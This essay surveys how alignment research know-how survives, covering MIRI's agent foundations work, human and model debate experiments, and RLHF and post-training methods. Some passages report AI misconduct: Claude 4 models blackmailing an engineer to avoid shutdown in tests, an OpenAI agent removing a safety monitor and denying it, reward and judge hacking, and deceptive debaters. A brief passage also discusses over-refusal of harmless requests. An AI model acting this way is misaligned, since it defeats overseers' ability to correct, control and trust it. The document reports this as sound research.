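Under the policy, people outside MIRI could know that a problem had been solved without knowing how. This happened for a time with the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns agents that modify themselves. Soares came across a solution while working mainly on the new directions. He wrote in November 2018 that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", and MIRI called it forthcoming in that year's fundraiser.

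In the same post, Soares wrote that no one involved expected the research to die soon. Two years later he judged that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory behind it was flawed. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to different projects.

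This episode suggests that insiders' confidence is a poor guide to whether such research is going well. Their taste may still have had some value, since they noticed the lack of progress and stopped. But an outsider who trusted them in 2018 could not have noticed it before they did.

### The end of the Agent Foundations team

MIRI's public programme continued for more than three years after its private one ended. In mid-2024, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, increasingly doubted that such work would produce significant results in time, because AI capabilities were advancing so quickly. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against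 both.

MIRI praised the team's output and did not claim that anyone had refuted the agenda, so this was closer to defunding, in the sense used earlier. A commenter who was helping the researchers find a new home reported that they had not yet chosen a leadership structure or a common agenda. They were likely to continue as individuals under an umbrella organisation, which would keep their skills in use but could leave them with less of a shared standard.

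Demski wrote about the closure in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), a little over a month after losing his job. He said he would mostly continue the same research. Looking back, he felt somewhat burned out by highly secretive work and found it hard to see how it could have a good effect on the world. Secret research also lacks the feedback that public research gets, and it seemed to him that this slowed it down significantly. He acknowledged that some people at MIRI disagreed.

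The effect of secrecy on speed remains uncertain because neither Soares's prediction nor Demski's impression comes from a comparison of similar projects, but secrecy's effect on the record is much clearer.

| | Public agent foundations work | Private research begun in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the problems | A research agenda from 2014 and the long essay "Embedded Agency", expanded in 2020 | Three general themes |
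| Results | Logical induction, functional decision theory, Cartesian frames, infra-Bayesianism | No technical account in the 2018 or 2020 update |
| Software | Very little to preserve | Haskell code, with no release announced in either update |
| Why MIRI stopped | Leaders doubted it would pay off in time | Leaders lost hope, for one or more of three possible reasons |
| Who could resume it | Former staff and outside readers | Former staff |

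Two of the public results date from 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one can consider. People outside MIRI took up infra-Bayesianism. ALTER (2024), an Israeli research organisation that had supported some of this work, reported that MATS scholars had contributed to it. MATS pairs scholars with mentors, so the papers may not have been enough by themselves, but without the papers few outsiders would have known about the theory.

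For the private programme, regaining the capability from artefacts alone (*Cₐ*) would take almost as much work as starting from nothing (*C₀*). A newcomer could not even use the public record as a warning, because someone who knows that an approach failed but not why cannot tell which parts to avoid.

Soares defended MIRI's secrecy by comparing its early ideas to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could safely ignore the notes and wait for the equations, so Soares saw little point in pressing MIRI's early ideas on anyone. But Maxwell worked from Faraday's notes, and MIRI had kept its own private. If a group stops before it has condensed its ideas into a theory, its rough notes are the most valuable thing it could leave.

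Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, drew a similar contrast in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. Speaking for himself, he called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk" that had produced a lot of good research. He thought an ambitious research push had been the right bet but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". He dated that push to 2020 and 2021, so he may have meant a different project from the one that began in 2017.

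### The community in 2026

The agenda has survived the loss of its main employer. Its researchers now work mostly as individuals or in very small groups and publish largely on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Demski, Altair, Sam Eisenstat and Alfred Harwood were all active in 2025. Altair and Harwood also run Dovetail, a research fellowship whose fellows write up their projects as forum posts. One fellow who joined in November 2025 has been extending earlier results about which agents must contain a model of the world.

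Conferences now provide some of the contact that a shared office used to. Iliad's *Announcing* invited applications for a five-day meeting on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in March 2026, the third in its series, with about 35 places. Its topics included logical induction, ten years after the paper. ILIAD, a larger conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, planned to bring 150 to 200 people to Berkeley in August 2026, with agent foundations as one topic among several. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to the size of the core community, although some of the 35 would have been newcomers and some practitioners would not have attended.

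The published output is modest and spread over several framings. *Theory*, a page of the 2025 review of AI safety, lists 10 outputs for natural abstractions, 6 for the learning-theoretic agenda (which includes infra-Bayesianism) and 4 for tiling agents, in addition to the 10 under agent foundations itself. These counts are approximate, and one research group complained in a comment to Arb Research that the titles listed as its outputs appeared to be made up. Work has continued in 2026, including *A Compositional Philosophy of Science for Agent Foundations*, a post from the week of the Pittsburgh meeting that links to Wentworth's account of his workshops.

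A few dozen people can preserve the agenda's general habits of thought, but some of its questions depend on far fewer people. One is the problem of tiling agents, which Demski describes in broader terms as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. The name alone would mislead an outsider. One reader of Demski's post asked whether "tiling" meant something like high-fidelity copying. Replies explained that an agent might preserve its safety and change everything else, and that the difficulty is in trusting a successor too intelligent to predict in detail.

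A newcomer who had only the theorems could have spent months on the wrong problem before finding this out. Demski plans to open more of his research calls to anyone, and says the first open calls have gone well. Listeners could hear him reject a definition and ask him why. If he also records the calls, people who revive the agenda later will have some of the failed attempts that the proofs leave out. They will need these even if language models do most of the proving.

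## Debate experiments: the craft behind the written protocol

Newcomers can grasp the purpose of debate research more easily than the purpose of a theorem in agent foundations, and the rules of a debate experiment fit on a page or two. But teams using similar rules have reached opposite results.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents argue in short statements before a human judge, so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do. If one debater lies, the other should be able to point to the false step, so the judge has to assess only that step. In theory, a judge limited to quick computations could use two perfect debaters to answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

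That result assumes flawless debaters and a judge who works like a program. To find out how people handle real arguments, researchers ran experiments in which human debaters stood in for future AI systems.

### Designing an experiment with human judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the experimental design in unusual detail, including choices that most methods sections leave out.

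An experimenter first needs questions with known answers that judges would struggle to find alone. The team, based at New York University, took reading comprehension questions about science fiction stories and kept those that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. Papers usually state such a filter but not which questions failed in practice. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe experiments at OpenAI in *Writeup*. They dropped a puzzle about slinkies because videos showed what happened but none of the debaters could explain why. Other questions looked sound until someone tried to argue for the wrong answer and found a reasonable case for it.

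The judge must also know less than the debaters. In New York the debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only what they quoted. Timing can still hint at which debater is dishonest. The dishonest debater often took longer to write, so the software showed the judge neither speech until both were submitted. Someone rebuilding the experiment without this precaution might never notice that judges were using the delay as a clue.

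In each round a debater could write 750 characters, up to 250 of them quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them. The judge could ask questions between rounds and decided when to end the debate. Papers seldom describe the versions that researchers tried and rejected. In this team's pilots without judge questions, debaters kept repeating the same points, judges stayed confused about basic matters, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been.

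The team paid judges by the hour and ranked them on a leaderboard by their average score:

*score = log₂(p) − 0.05t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and ended up 90% sure of the correct answer scored −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25. One who also continued twice but ended up 90% sure of the wrong answer scored −3.42. Readers can't tell from the formula whether the judges cared about their scores. Michael and colleagues found that judges often stopped too soon, perhaps because another round took effort that wasn't counted in the formula.

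Judge training is harder to describe. Judges saw the correct answer after every debate, and the group met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. An appendix records the advice to judges from these meetings, which was to ask for quotations from parts of the story nobody had mentioned, to hide their frustration, and not to believe a debater just for being responsive. The better half of the judges were right in at least 90% of human debates. The best two, who both co-wrote the paper, made no mistakes in 36 debates. They may have been talented, well practised, or more familiar with the design than anyone else.

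Finally, the experimenter needs a baseline for debate. The team used what it calls consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. This imitates a system that has learned to sound right to its human raters. The comparison depends heavily on how well the adviser lies, which is hard to specify in a paper. Dishonest human advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time, but the language model GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time.

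### OpenAI's changing rules

The OpenAI experiments, which began in 2019, show how much work can go into a protocol before anyone measures its accuracy. Barnes and colleagues planned to show short written debates to online workers and compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. The researchers worried that the workers were rushing, so they switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters. Even when these judges spent about an hour on a debate, the method did not work reliably.

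The team then stopped making statistical comparisons and set a target with two conditions. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate, and it should "feel to the experimenters and the participants" that dishonesty was at a fundamental disadvantage. Only people who had taken part in the debates could judge whether the second condition was met.

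The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. A dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air in one sentence and only the ice in the next. The character limit left the honest debater too little room to explain the change in meaning.

The researchers usually met a dishonest tactic with a new rule. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), list the tactics and the rules, including these:

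| What went wrong | Rule the researchers added |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater avoided precise answers | Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim |
| Individually true claims gave a false impression | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Words changed meaning between rounds | A debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier round |
| A debater kept returning to the same question | Choosing the next claim costs a small part of the score |

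The researchers found no rule to deal with the last problem on their list, obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a fatal error without knowing where the error is. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the error either, and can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound but complicated argument, so the judge can't tell the two cases apart. If one step in a thousand is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

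The researchers could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. Checking the whole argument would defeat the purpose of debate. The PSPACE result does not help, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

These two posts record failures that most research groups never write down. Someone who used the posts to revive the agenda would know which simple rule sets failed and how dishonest debaters defeated them.

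### From null results to positive ones

The next experiments tested simpler forms of debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 freelance writers argued for correct and incorrect answers and picked supporting quotations. The researchers then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the story. Workers who also had the quotations did better than those who had only the story, but adding the arguments brought no further benefit. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. People again performed about equally well with and without the arguments.

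Michael and colleagues, in the same university group, obtained a positive result a year later. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from the university's debating team, took part in 413 sessions as debaters and judges. In some sessions, GPT-4 was the debater or adviser.

| Debaters or adviser | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| Human | Single adviser | 96 | 74% |
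| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Single adviser | 76 | 80% |

The difference between the two human formats was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The difference between the two GPT-4 formats was not.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on similar stories, with models and people as judges. According to Quanta Magazine, model judges that could not read the story were right 76% of the time when the debaters had been optimised to be persuasive, and 54% without a debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models by having them debate copies of themselves. This significantly improved judges' accuracy, which earlier attempts to train debaters had not done.

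Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested model judges on a wider range of tasks. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the result depended on whether the debaters had information hidden from the judge. When they had no private text, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

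### Debate research in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have tested human judges who already hold an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate beat a single adviser by 4–10%. On COVID-19 claims, it raised accuracy by up to 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% for sceptics.

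Carro and colleagues chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments and recruited 507 people online for several versions of their experiment. In the basic version, each participant answered one question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 correct answers out of 92). With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but chance could explain the difference between the two final figures.

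Other researchers now use debate to train models, with another model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with known answers. When they trained a single model for the judge's approval, its reward kept rising while its true accuracy peaked early and then fell. Debate training reduced this problem. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (July 2026) also reports more accurate answers, but some debaters learned to win the judge's approval without being right.

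The adversarial part of debate may matter less than its advocates expected. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), models produced several attempts and the researchers kept the one the judge rated highest. Improving both sides this way worked no better than improving one side against a fixed critic. Jacob Pfau reported in a follow-up comment that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, but searching for the harshest critique added very little in most settings.

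The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied what debate would have to achieve for a developer to rely on it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input among the requirements. The institute's researchers hoped that prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, would solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained models under this protocol and found that the incentives went wrong even though the rewards matched the theory's assumptions.

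### Why the results diverged

The change between 2022 and 2023 may have happened because the researchers had become better at running debates, but they changed many things at once.

| | Parrish and colleagues, single-turn study | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 online workers | 19 people who judged repeatedly and got feedback |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds with the full text | Debaters' quotations only |
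| Exchange | One argument per side | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
| Debaters | 14 freelance writers | Mostly members of a debating team |
| Comparison | Same story, with or without quotations, but no arguments | One adviser, wrong half the time |

Both studies drew on the same collection of stories and questions, but only the 2022 judges could ignore the arguments and search the text. The studies also made different comparisons, which may matter most. The 2022 study tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen quotations. The 2023 study, by Michael and colleagues, tested whether two opposed experts are better than one who may be lying. Both results could be correct, since the 2023 study had no judges who saw only the quotations. Kenton's 2024 results fit this reading, because debate beat a single adviser but did not reliably beat direct answering.

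Stronger debaters explain part of the pattern. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in New York, the judges, software and rules stayed largely the same, but the advantage of debate disappeared. About 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Michael told Quanta that the 2024 experiments showed results because the models had finally become good enough at debating. However, debater skill does not explain the earlier null results well, because Parrish and colleagues had chosen their writers from 112 applicants and paid them a bonus each time they persuaded a judge.

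Chance alone could account for much of the 2023 result, but it is unlikely to explain the whole series of findings. With so few sessions, a rough 95% interval for the ten-point advantage runs from about zero to 20 points, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. But other teams have since found that debate helps human judges, on different questions and with different debaters. The New York group had also published two null results, so it was not reporting only its successes.

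Nobody appears to have given trained and untrained judges the same debates, which is the test needed to isolate the judges' skill. The indirect evidence is mixed. In 38% of the debates that New York judges got wrong, they had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% they had stopped after one round. More training might have prevented some of these mistakes. But the people in Carro's basic experiment improved with no training and only one debate each. Training may even have exaggerated the 2023 result, because the judges had practised on debates for months before the team introduced the single adviser in June.

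So skill in designing experiments probably mattered more between 2022 and 2023 than skill in judging. The researchers learned to hide the story completely, keep the debate open-ended and let the judge ask questions. This was relational tacit knowledge, and they have since written it down.

### What a new group would inherit

The archive would let a newcomer start quickly. Michael and colleagues released their software, data, prompts and advice to judges. Parrish and colleagues released 2,944 arguments with the judges' decisions. *Arguing for the Truth* is by someone with a non-technical background who built a debate experiment with models, using only the published literature. *Cₐ*, the cost of working from artefacts only, must therefore be fairly low for building such an experiment.

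Experiments with human judges take more work. Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from their first pilots to their final results, though they spent part of that time building software that others can now reuse. Somebody has to recruit debaters, arrange for them to be online at similar times, and notice when judges lose interest. A transcript records what a judge typed but not whether they read the last speech carefully.

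If the few groups that train judges disbanded, other people could supply much of this skill. Experimental psychologists routinely recruit participants and keep them motivated, and Carro's team, based mainly at Argentine universities, used standard survey software and an online recruitment service. Experience of how debates go wrong would be harder to replace. If a new group's dishonest debaters were unskilled, almost any protocol would make its judges look accurate. The group could check the judges' decisions against known answers, but it would have no way to tell that a more skilled dishonest debater would have won. Michael and colleagues concede that their judges' high accuracy may partly reflect mistakes by dishonest debaters, and that such mistakes are difficult to identify afterwards.

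Much of that experience belongs to a small network. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* thanks Irving, Bowman, Perez, Michael, Rein, Arnesen and Akbir Khan, and nearly every experiment described here up to early 2024 involved at least one of them. Irving co-wrote the 2018 proposal, took part in the OpenAI experiments and later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. He and Pfau have since helped to found Resolution, an alignment organisation that, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, aims to have 40–80 staff within two years. Pfau has posted *Scalable oversight at Resolution* and announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The agenda is therefore well supported, but a single organisation now employs several of the people who know it best.

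### Replacing the human judge

Using a model as the judge removes most of the practical difficulty. Its instructions fit in a text file, boredom doesn't affect its decisions, and anyone with the same weights and settings can repeat the experiment. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from model judges, compared with 507 from people. With a model judge, the procedure is almost completely codified, at least while the model remains available.

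But the results do not carry over from people to models, or even from one model to another. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not a statistically significant change. Both models probably knew many of the answers already, so they had less to learn from the debates than people did. Models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs are also poor substitutes for real people in a study of human error, because they make fewer mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that these models were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for real people.

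The judge's ability also matters. In tests on code, logic and mathematics, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. The choice of measure also takes some care. The paper's discussion explains that a lone adviser can make judges more inclined to agree, so raw accuracy may hide which kind of mistake they are making.

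Whether leaving people out removes the thing being studied depends on the purpose of the experiment. In the paper based on this work, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues say they are testing debate as a way to produce training rewards, and not mainly as a way to help people. Developers would probably use a model judge for this, because people are too slow and expensive to score every answer. A model judge is therefore the right thing to study, and human craft has little to do with the result. If the purpose is to find out whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, the experiment has to include people.

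The two purposes overlap when someone has to make the model judge trustworthy. *RL on Debate Games* assumes that developers will do this, for example by tuning the judge to agree with human verdicts on a necessarily small collection of debates. Any mistakes in those verdicts could affect every reward the judge later gives. A group that still knew how to train careful human judges would be most useful for producing that collection. A group about to disband could leave such a collection behind, along with the judges' reasons and a record of the debates they judged incorrectly.

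## Reward modelling and post-training: know-how inside AI companies

Reward modelling, like debate, starts from human judgments, but many of the people who do it work for companies that sell the resulting models and keep much of the method private. An outsider can read the main equations in an afternoon and download programs that implement them, but the equations cover little of the work.

### From comparisons to a released model

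The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 version, which trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Developers first train a pretrained model to imitate human-written summaries (supervised fine-tuning). They then show labellers two summaries of the same post and ask which is better.

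A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each summary a score. If *r_w* is the score of the preferred summary and *r_l* the score of the rejected one, training reduces

*loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)*, where *σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))*

The function *σ* turns the gap between the scores into the probability that a labeller would make the choice they did. A gap of 2 in favour of the chosen summary gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. If the reward model instead scores the rejected summary 2 points higher, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

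Next, the language model writes summaries of its own and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in this early work, adjusts the language model's weights to increase

*R = r − β × KL*

Here *r* is the score, and *KL* measures how far the model's probabilities have moved since fine-tuning. The penalty discourages the model from producing kinds of text that the labellers never compared.

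Developers also have to check whether the model is gaming the reward. In two runs with its smallest model, Huang's team saw *KL* reach about 50 and 85. With *β* at 0.05, the penalties were only 2.5 and 4.25 points, and *R* was still higher than in other runs, so anyone who watched only the reward would have picked these two as the best. But the model had started running words together without spaces, and a separate judge model preferred its summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best of the larger models.

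Companies have to balance safety training against the other things users want. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user asking for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and considers it a mistake to raise ethical objections first. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests more often can also make it refuse harmless ones, so companies have to decide how many harmless requests they are willing to have refused.

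Finally, someone decides whether to release the model. Anthropic assessed the alignment of its Claude 4 models while training them and found several problems, including that they sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, did very well on most of the company's tests. But Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concede in *Teaching Claude Why* that their auditing cannot rule out situations in which the model would take catastrophic action. The release decision therefore depends on how much untested risk the company will accept.

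### Secret, unwritten and hard to write

The two equations describe how to fit the reward model and how to train against it, but not how to choose what to compare, what to tell the labellers, or when to stop. Several kinds of knowledge are missing, and they would need different remedies if the work ever stopped.

Some of this know-how is secret. For example, Anthropic trains Claude with a preference model, a kind of reward model, that only company staff can run, although the company could release it as a file.

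Other knowledge was never written down. OpenAI published the comparisons from its summarisation project, numbered by batch, but said little about what the batches were. The smallest reward model that Huang and colleagues trained predicted the labellers' choices 77% of the time in batch 13 but only 51% of the time, about chance, in batch 11. Somebody at OpenAI probably knew what had changed between the batches, but a newcomer can only guess whether it was the labellers, their instructions or the summaries.

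It is hard to write down what makes an answer good. When Anthropic's researchers tried to improve Claude's behaviour in the blackmail tests, selecting training examples with the preference model worked worse than keeping every example in which the assistant behaved acceptably. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model poorly captured what appropriate behaviour looks like in such situations, even though it was built to represent such judgments. They got better results with a paragraph of instructions about honesty and respect for rules, so people can put part of this knowledge into words once they know what is missing.

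### Details left out of papers

PPO is an example of how much a published description can omit. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists the choices a programmer has to match to reproduce OpenAI's PPO results on games and simulated robots. Thirteen apply to every task, and the rest apply to particular kinds of task or network. One of the 37 is a small constant in the program that updates the network's weights. OpenAI set it to 0.00001 but did not mention it in the PPO paper or give users an option to change it.

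OpenAI's results changed as its programmers revised the code. Three versions scored 274.8, 114.3 and 409.3 on the Atari game Breakout. Two other libraries that closely copied the last version scored about 400, while a third that did not copy it closely scored 201.

*Implementation Matters in Deep RL*, by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, compared PPO with TRPO, the older algorithm PPO was meant to improve on, and found that most of PPO's advantage came from details that appeared only in the code or that papers described as minor. Researchers who had read only the papers would have credited the improvement to the wrong idea. Later tests found that one PPO detail, rescaling numbers within each small batch, made little difference, so a newcomer has to run experiments to find out which details are important.

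Huang's team found 25 such details in the summarisation project, including these:

- The program needs one marker for the end of a summary and a different one for padding short texts to equal length. If it uses the same marker for both, the model does not learn to stop.
- OpenAI's paper gave *1/(d + 1)* for the spread of some initial weights, where *d* is the width of the network, but its code used *1/√(d + 1)*. For a network 2,048 units wide, these differ by a factor of about 45.
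- The paper reported a million training episodes but the dataset had only 116,722 posts, so the team guessed that OpenAI had gone through the posts repeatedly.
- OpenAI's released model always ended its summaries properly. The team suspected that OpenAI had given a fixed score of −1 to any summary without an end marker.

The last guess also depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every score leaves the reward model's loss unchanged, so a score of −1 is meaningful only relative to a chosen zero. OpenAI had shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

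The reconstruction worked, and the team's two larger models produced better summaries than the one OpenAI had released. But the researchers had OpenAI's code, data and model to consult, and they chose summarisation because bad summaries are easy to spot. Judging 800 lines of model-written code would have been harder. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), popular open-source tools still differ widely in how they implement these algorithms, so standardisation has not solved the problem either.

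### What open recipes have codified

Some developers now publish nearly everything. Tülu 3, a post-training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2024, has three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning. The second, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on comparisons between answers. The third, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses a program to check whether answers are correct, for example in mathematics. Neither of the last two stages uses a trained reward model to score answers, so the recipe preserves more about the rest of post-training than about reward modelling.

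*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that all three stages of the recipe carried over easily to Ai2's OLMo 2 models with adjusted settings, but the work still required some judgment. The researchers noticed that a model was giving made-up dates for its knowledge cutoff and starting answers with "As an AI language model". They linked this to training examples that mentioned such dates, and removed those examples. Newcomers can copy the cleaned dataset, but they would have to notice similar problems themselves.

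Ai2 went further with its next family of models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release that includes the data, code and intermediate models from every stage of training. Other researchers used this release in *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what a model was trained on. They repeated each post-training stage with Ai2's data and needed only a paragraph to describe the settings for each. They started the second and third stages from Ai2's intermediate models, so they did not have to get every stage right in succession.

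Even with this much openness, outsiders can miss details of a training run. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated the post-training of a small OLMo 2 model with Ai2's published program. The version it used averaged the errors over the words in a batch by default, whereas Ai2's own run had added them up. Ai2's run had also started from an intermediate model that is not public. Ai2's log, which it had published along with its paper and code, showed both differences.

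The Swiss model Apertus 1.5, a successor from 2026, also comes with versions saved after each stage. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the Apertus developers did reinforcement learning before preference optimisation, whereas Ai2 did reinforcement learning last for OLMo 2. Outsiders can use the saved versions to measure what each stage changed, but not to find out why the two groups chose different orders.

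*Cₐ*, the cost of working from artefacts alone, is therefore probably low for turning a medium-sized pretrained model into a competent assistant. The gap between open and company models is harder to measure because companies publish much less. Ai2's largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and settings that suit it may not suit a much larger one. Companies also learn from their customers. OpenAI notes that real use brings up unusual cases that appear only at scale, and an open developer with few users will not see them. Interviewees told MATS Research that nobody outside the leading companies can study the work of building safety measures into commercial models.

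### Published values and unpublished training

Companies publish much more about how they want their models to behave than about how they train them to do it. OpenAI's Model Spec is the best-known example. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 revision, which reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also added a section on supporting human oversight, correction and shutdown.

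In March, OpenAI described its Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". The company leaves out the exact training recipes because these can change while the intended behaviour stays the same. It has also published tests for checking whether models comply. Outsiders therefore have a description of the goal and a way to measure progress, but not the method. OpenAI calls implementing the Spec well "both an art and an active area of research".

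OpenAI's own models still fall short of its Model Spec. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that a week before the revision, OpenAI had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI says that training may lag behind the latest version of the Spec or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and that no training covers every situation. It adds that a model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company is exploring new training methods and has promised to share results later.

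The Spec is also an incomplete record of the intended behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not show a reader or a model what to do when the values conflict. OpenAI says that dozens of people have contributed text because no single person can keep all the behaviours, the training process and their consequences in mind. Much of what they know about difficult cases is probably collective, and a reorganisation could break it up even if nobody left the company.

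Anthropic has published more of its method. Kutasov and colleagues describe how they reduced misbehaviour in three fictional tests that gave the model opportunities to commit blackmail, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Words or word pieces | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The assistant behaves acceptably in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
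| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| The assistant advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last dataset was the most efficient, although it resembled the tests least. Claude wrote the dilemmas and the advice, then rewrote the advice to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it intends Claude to behave. Without that rewrite, the rate was 19%. A competitor who knew the general idea but skipped this step would have gained almost nothing and might have concluded that the idea was wrong.

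The researchers warn that other organisations may find that "implementation details matter in ways we haven't documented". They also admit that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and interviews could not recover an understanding that nobody has yet.

### Which lessons carry over

If a lesson works only with one company's models and tools, publishing it does little for anyone else. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) used open models to test whether three lessons about fine-tuning held in new settings.

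The first was Anthropic's finding that it helps to teach a model the reasons for a behaviour. Researchers there trained a small model to put the final answers to maths questions in a box. When trained on examples alone, it boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of question. When each training answer began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But a neutral sentence that did not mention boxes still produced 62.5%, so the stated reason accounts for only part of the effect. The researchers cannot explain why the neutral sentence helped.

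The second lesson was that training on text written by a different model can damage a model's abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this on models from a project on model spec midtraining, a method Anthropic proposed in which a model reads documents about its intended behaviour before fine-tuning. The original researchers had not reported any tests of general ability. De la Fuente and Conmy found that scores on difficult science questions had dropped. They recovered most of the loss by mixing the model's own answers to unrelated questions into the training from the start. Adding those answers afterwards also restored the scores, but eroded the behaviour the training was meant to produce.

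The third lesson was that later training can undo earlier training even when the new data is harmless. A model made safer through fine-tuning alone lost 88% of the improvement at its worst point. Another model, which had first been trained on documents about the intended behaviour, lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

De la Fuente and Conmy admit that none of these results is very surprising, and they did not test reinforcement learning. Still, the two researchers could check and extend a company's findings because the models were public. A newcomer would have the general lessons but still need to work out the right mixture and order for each new model.

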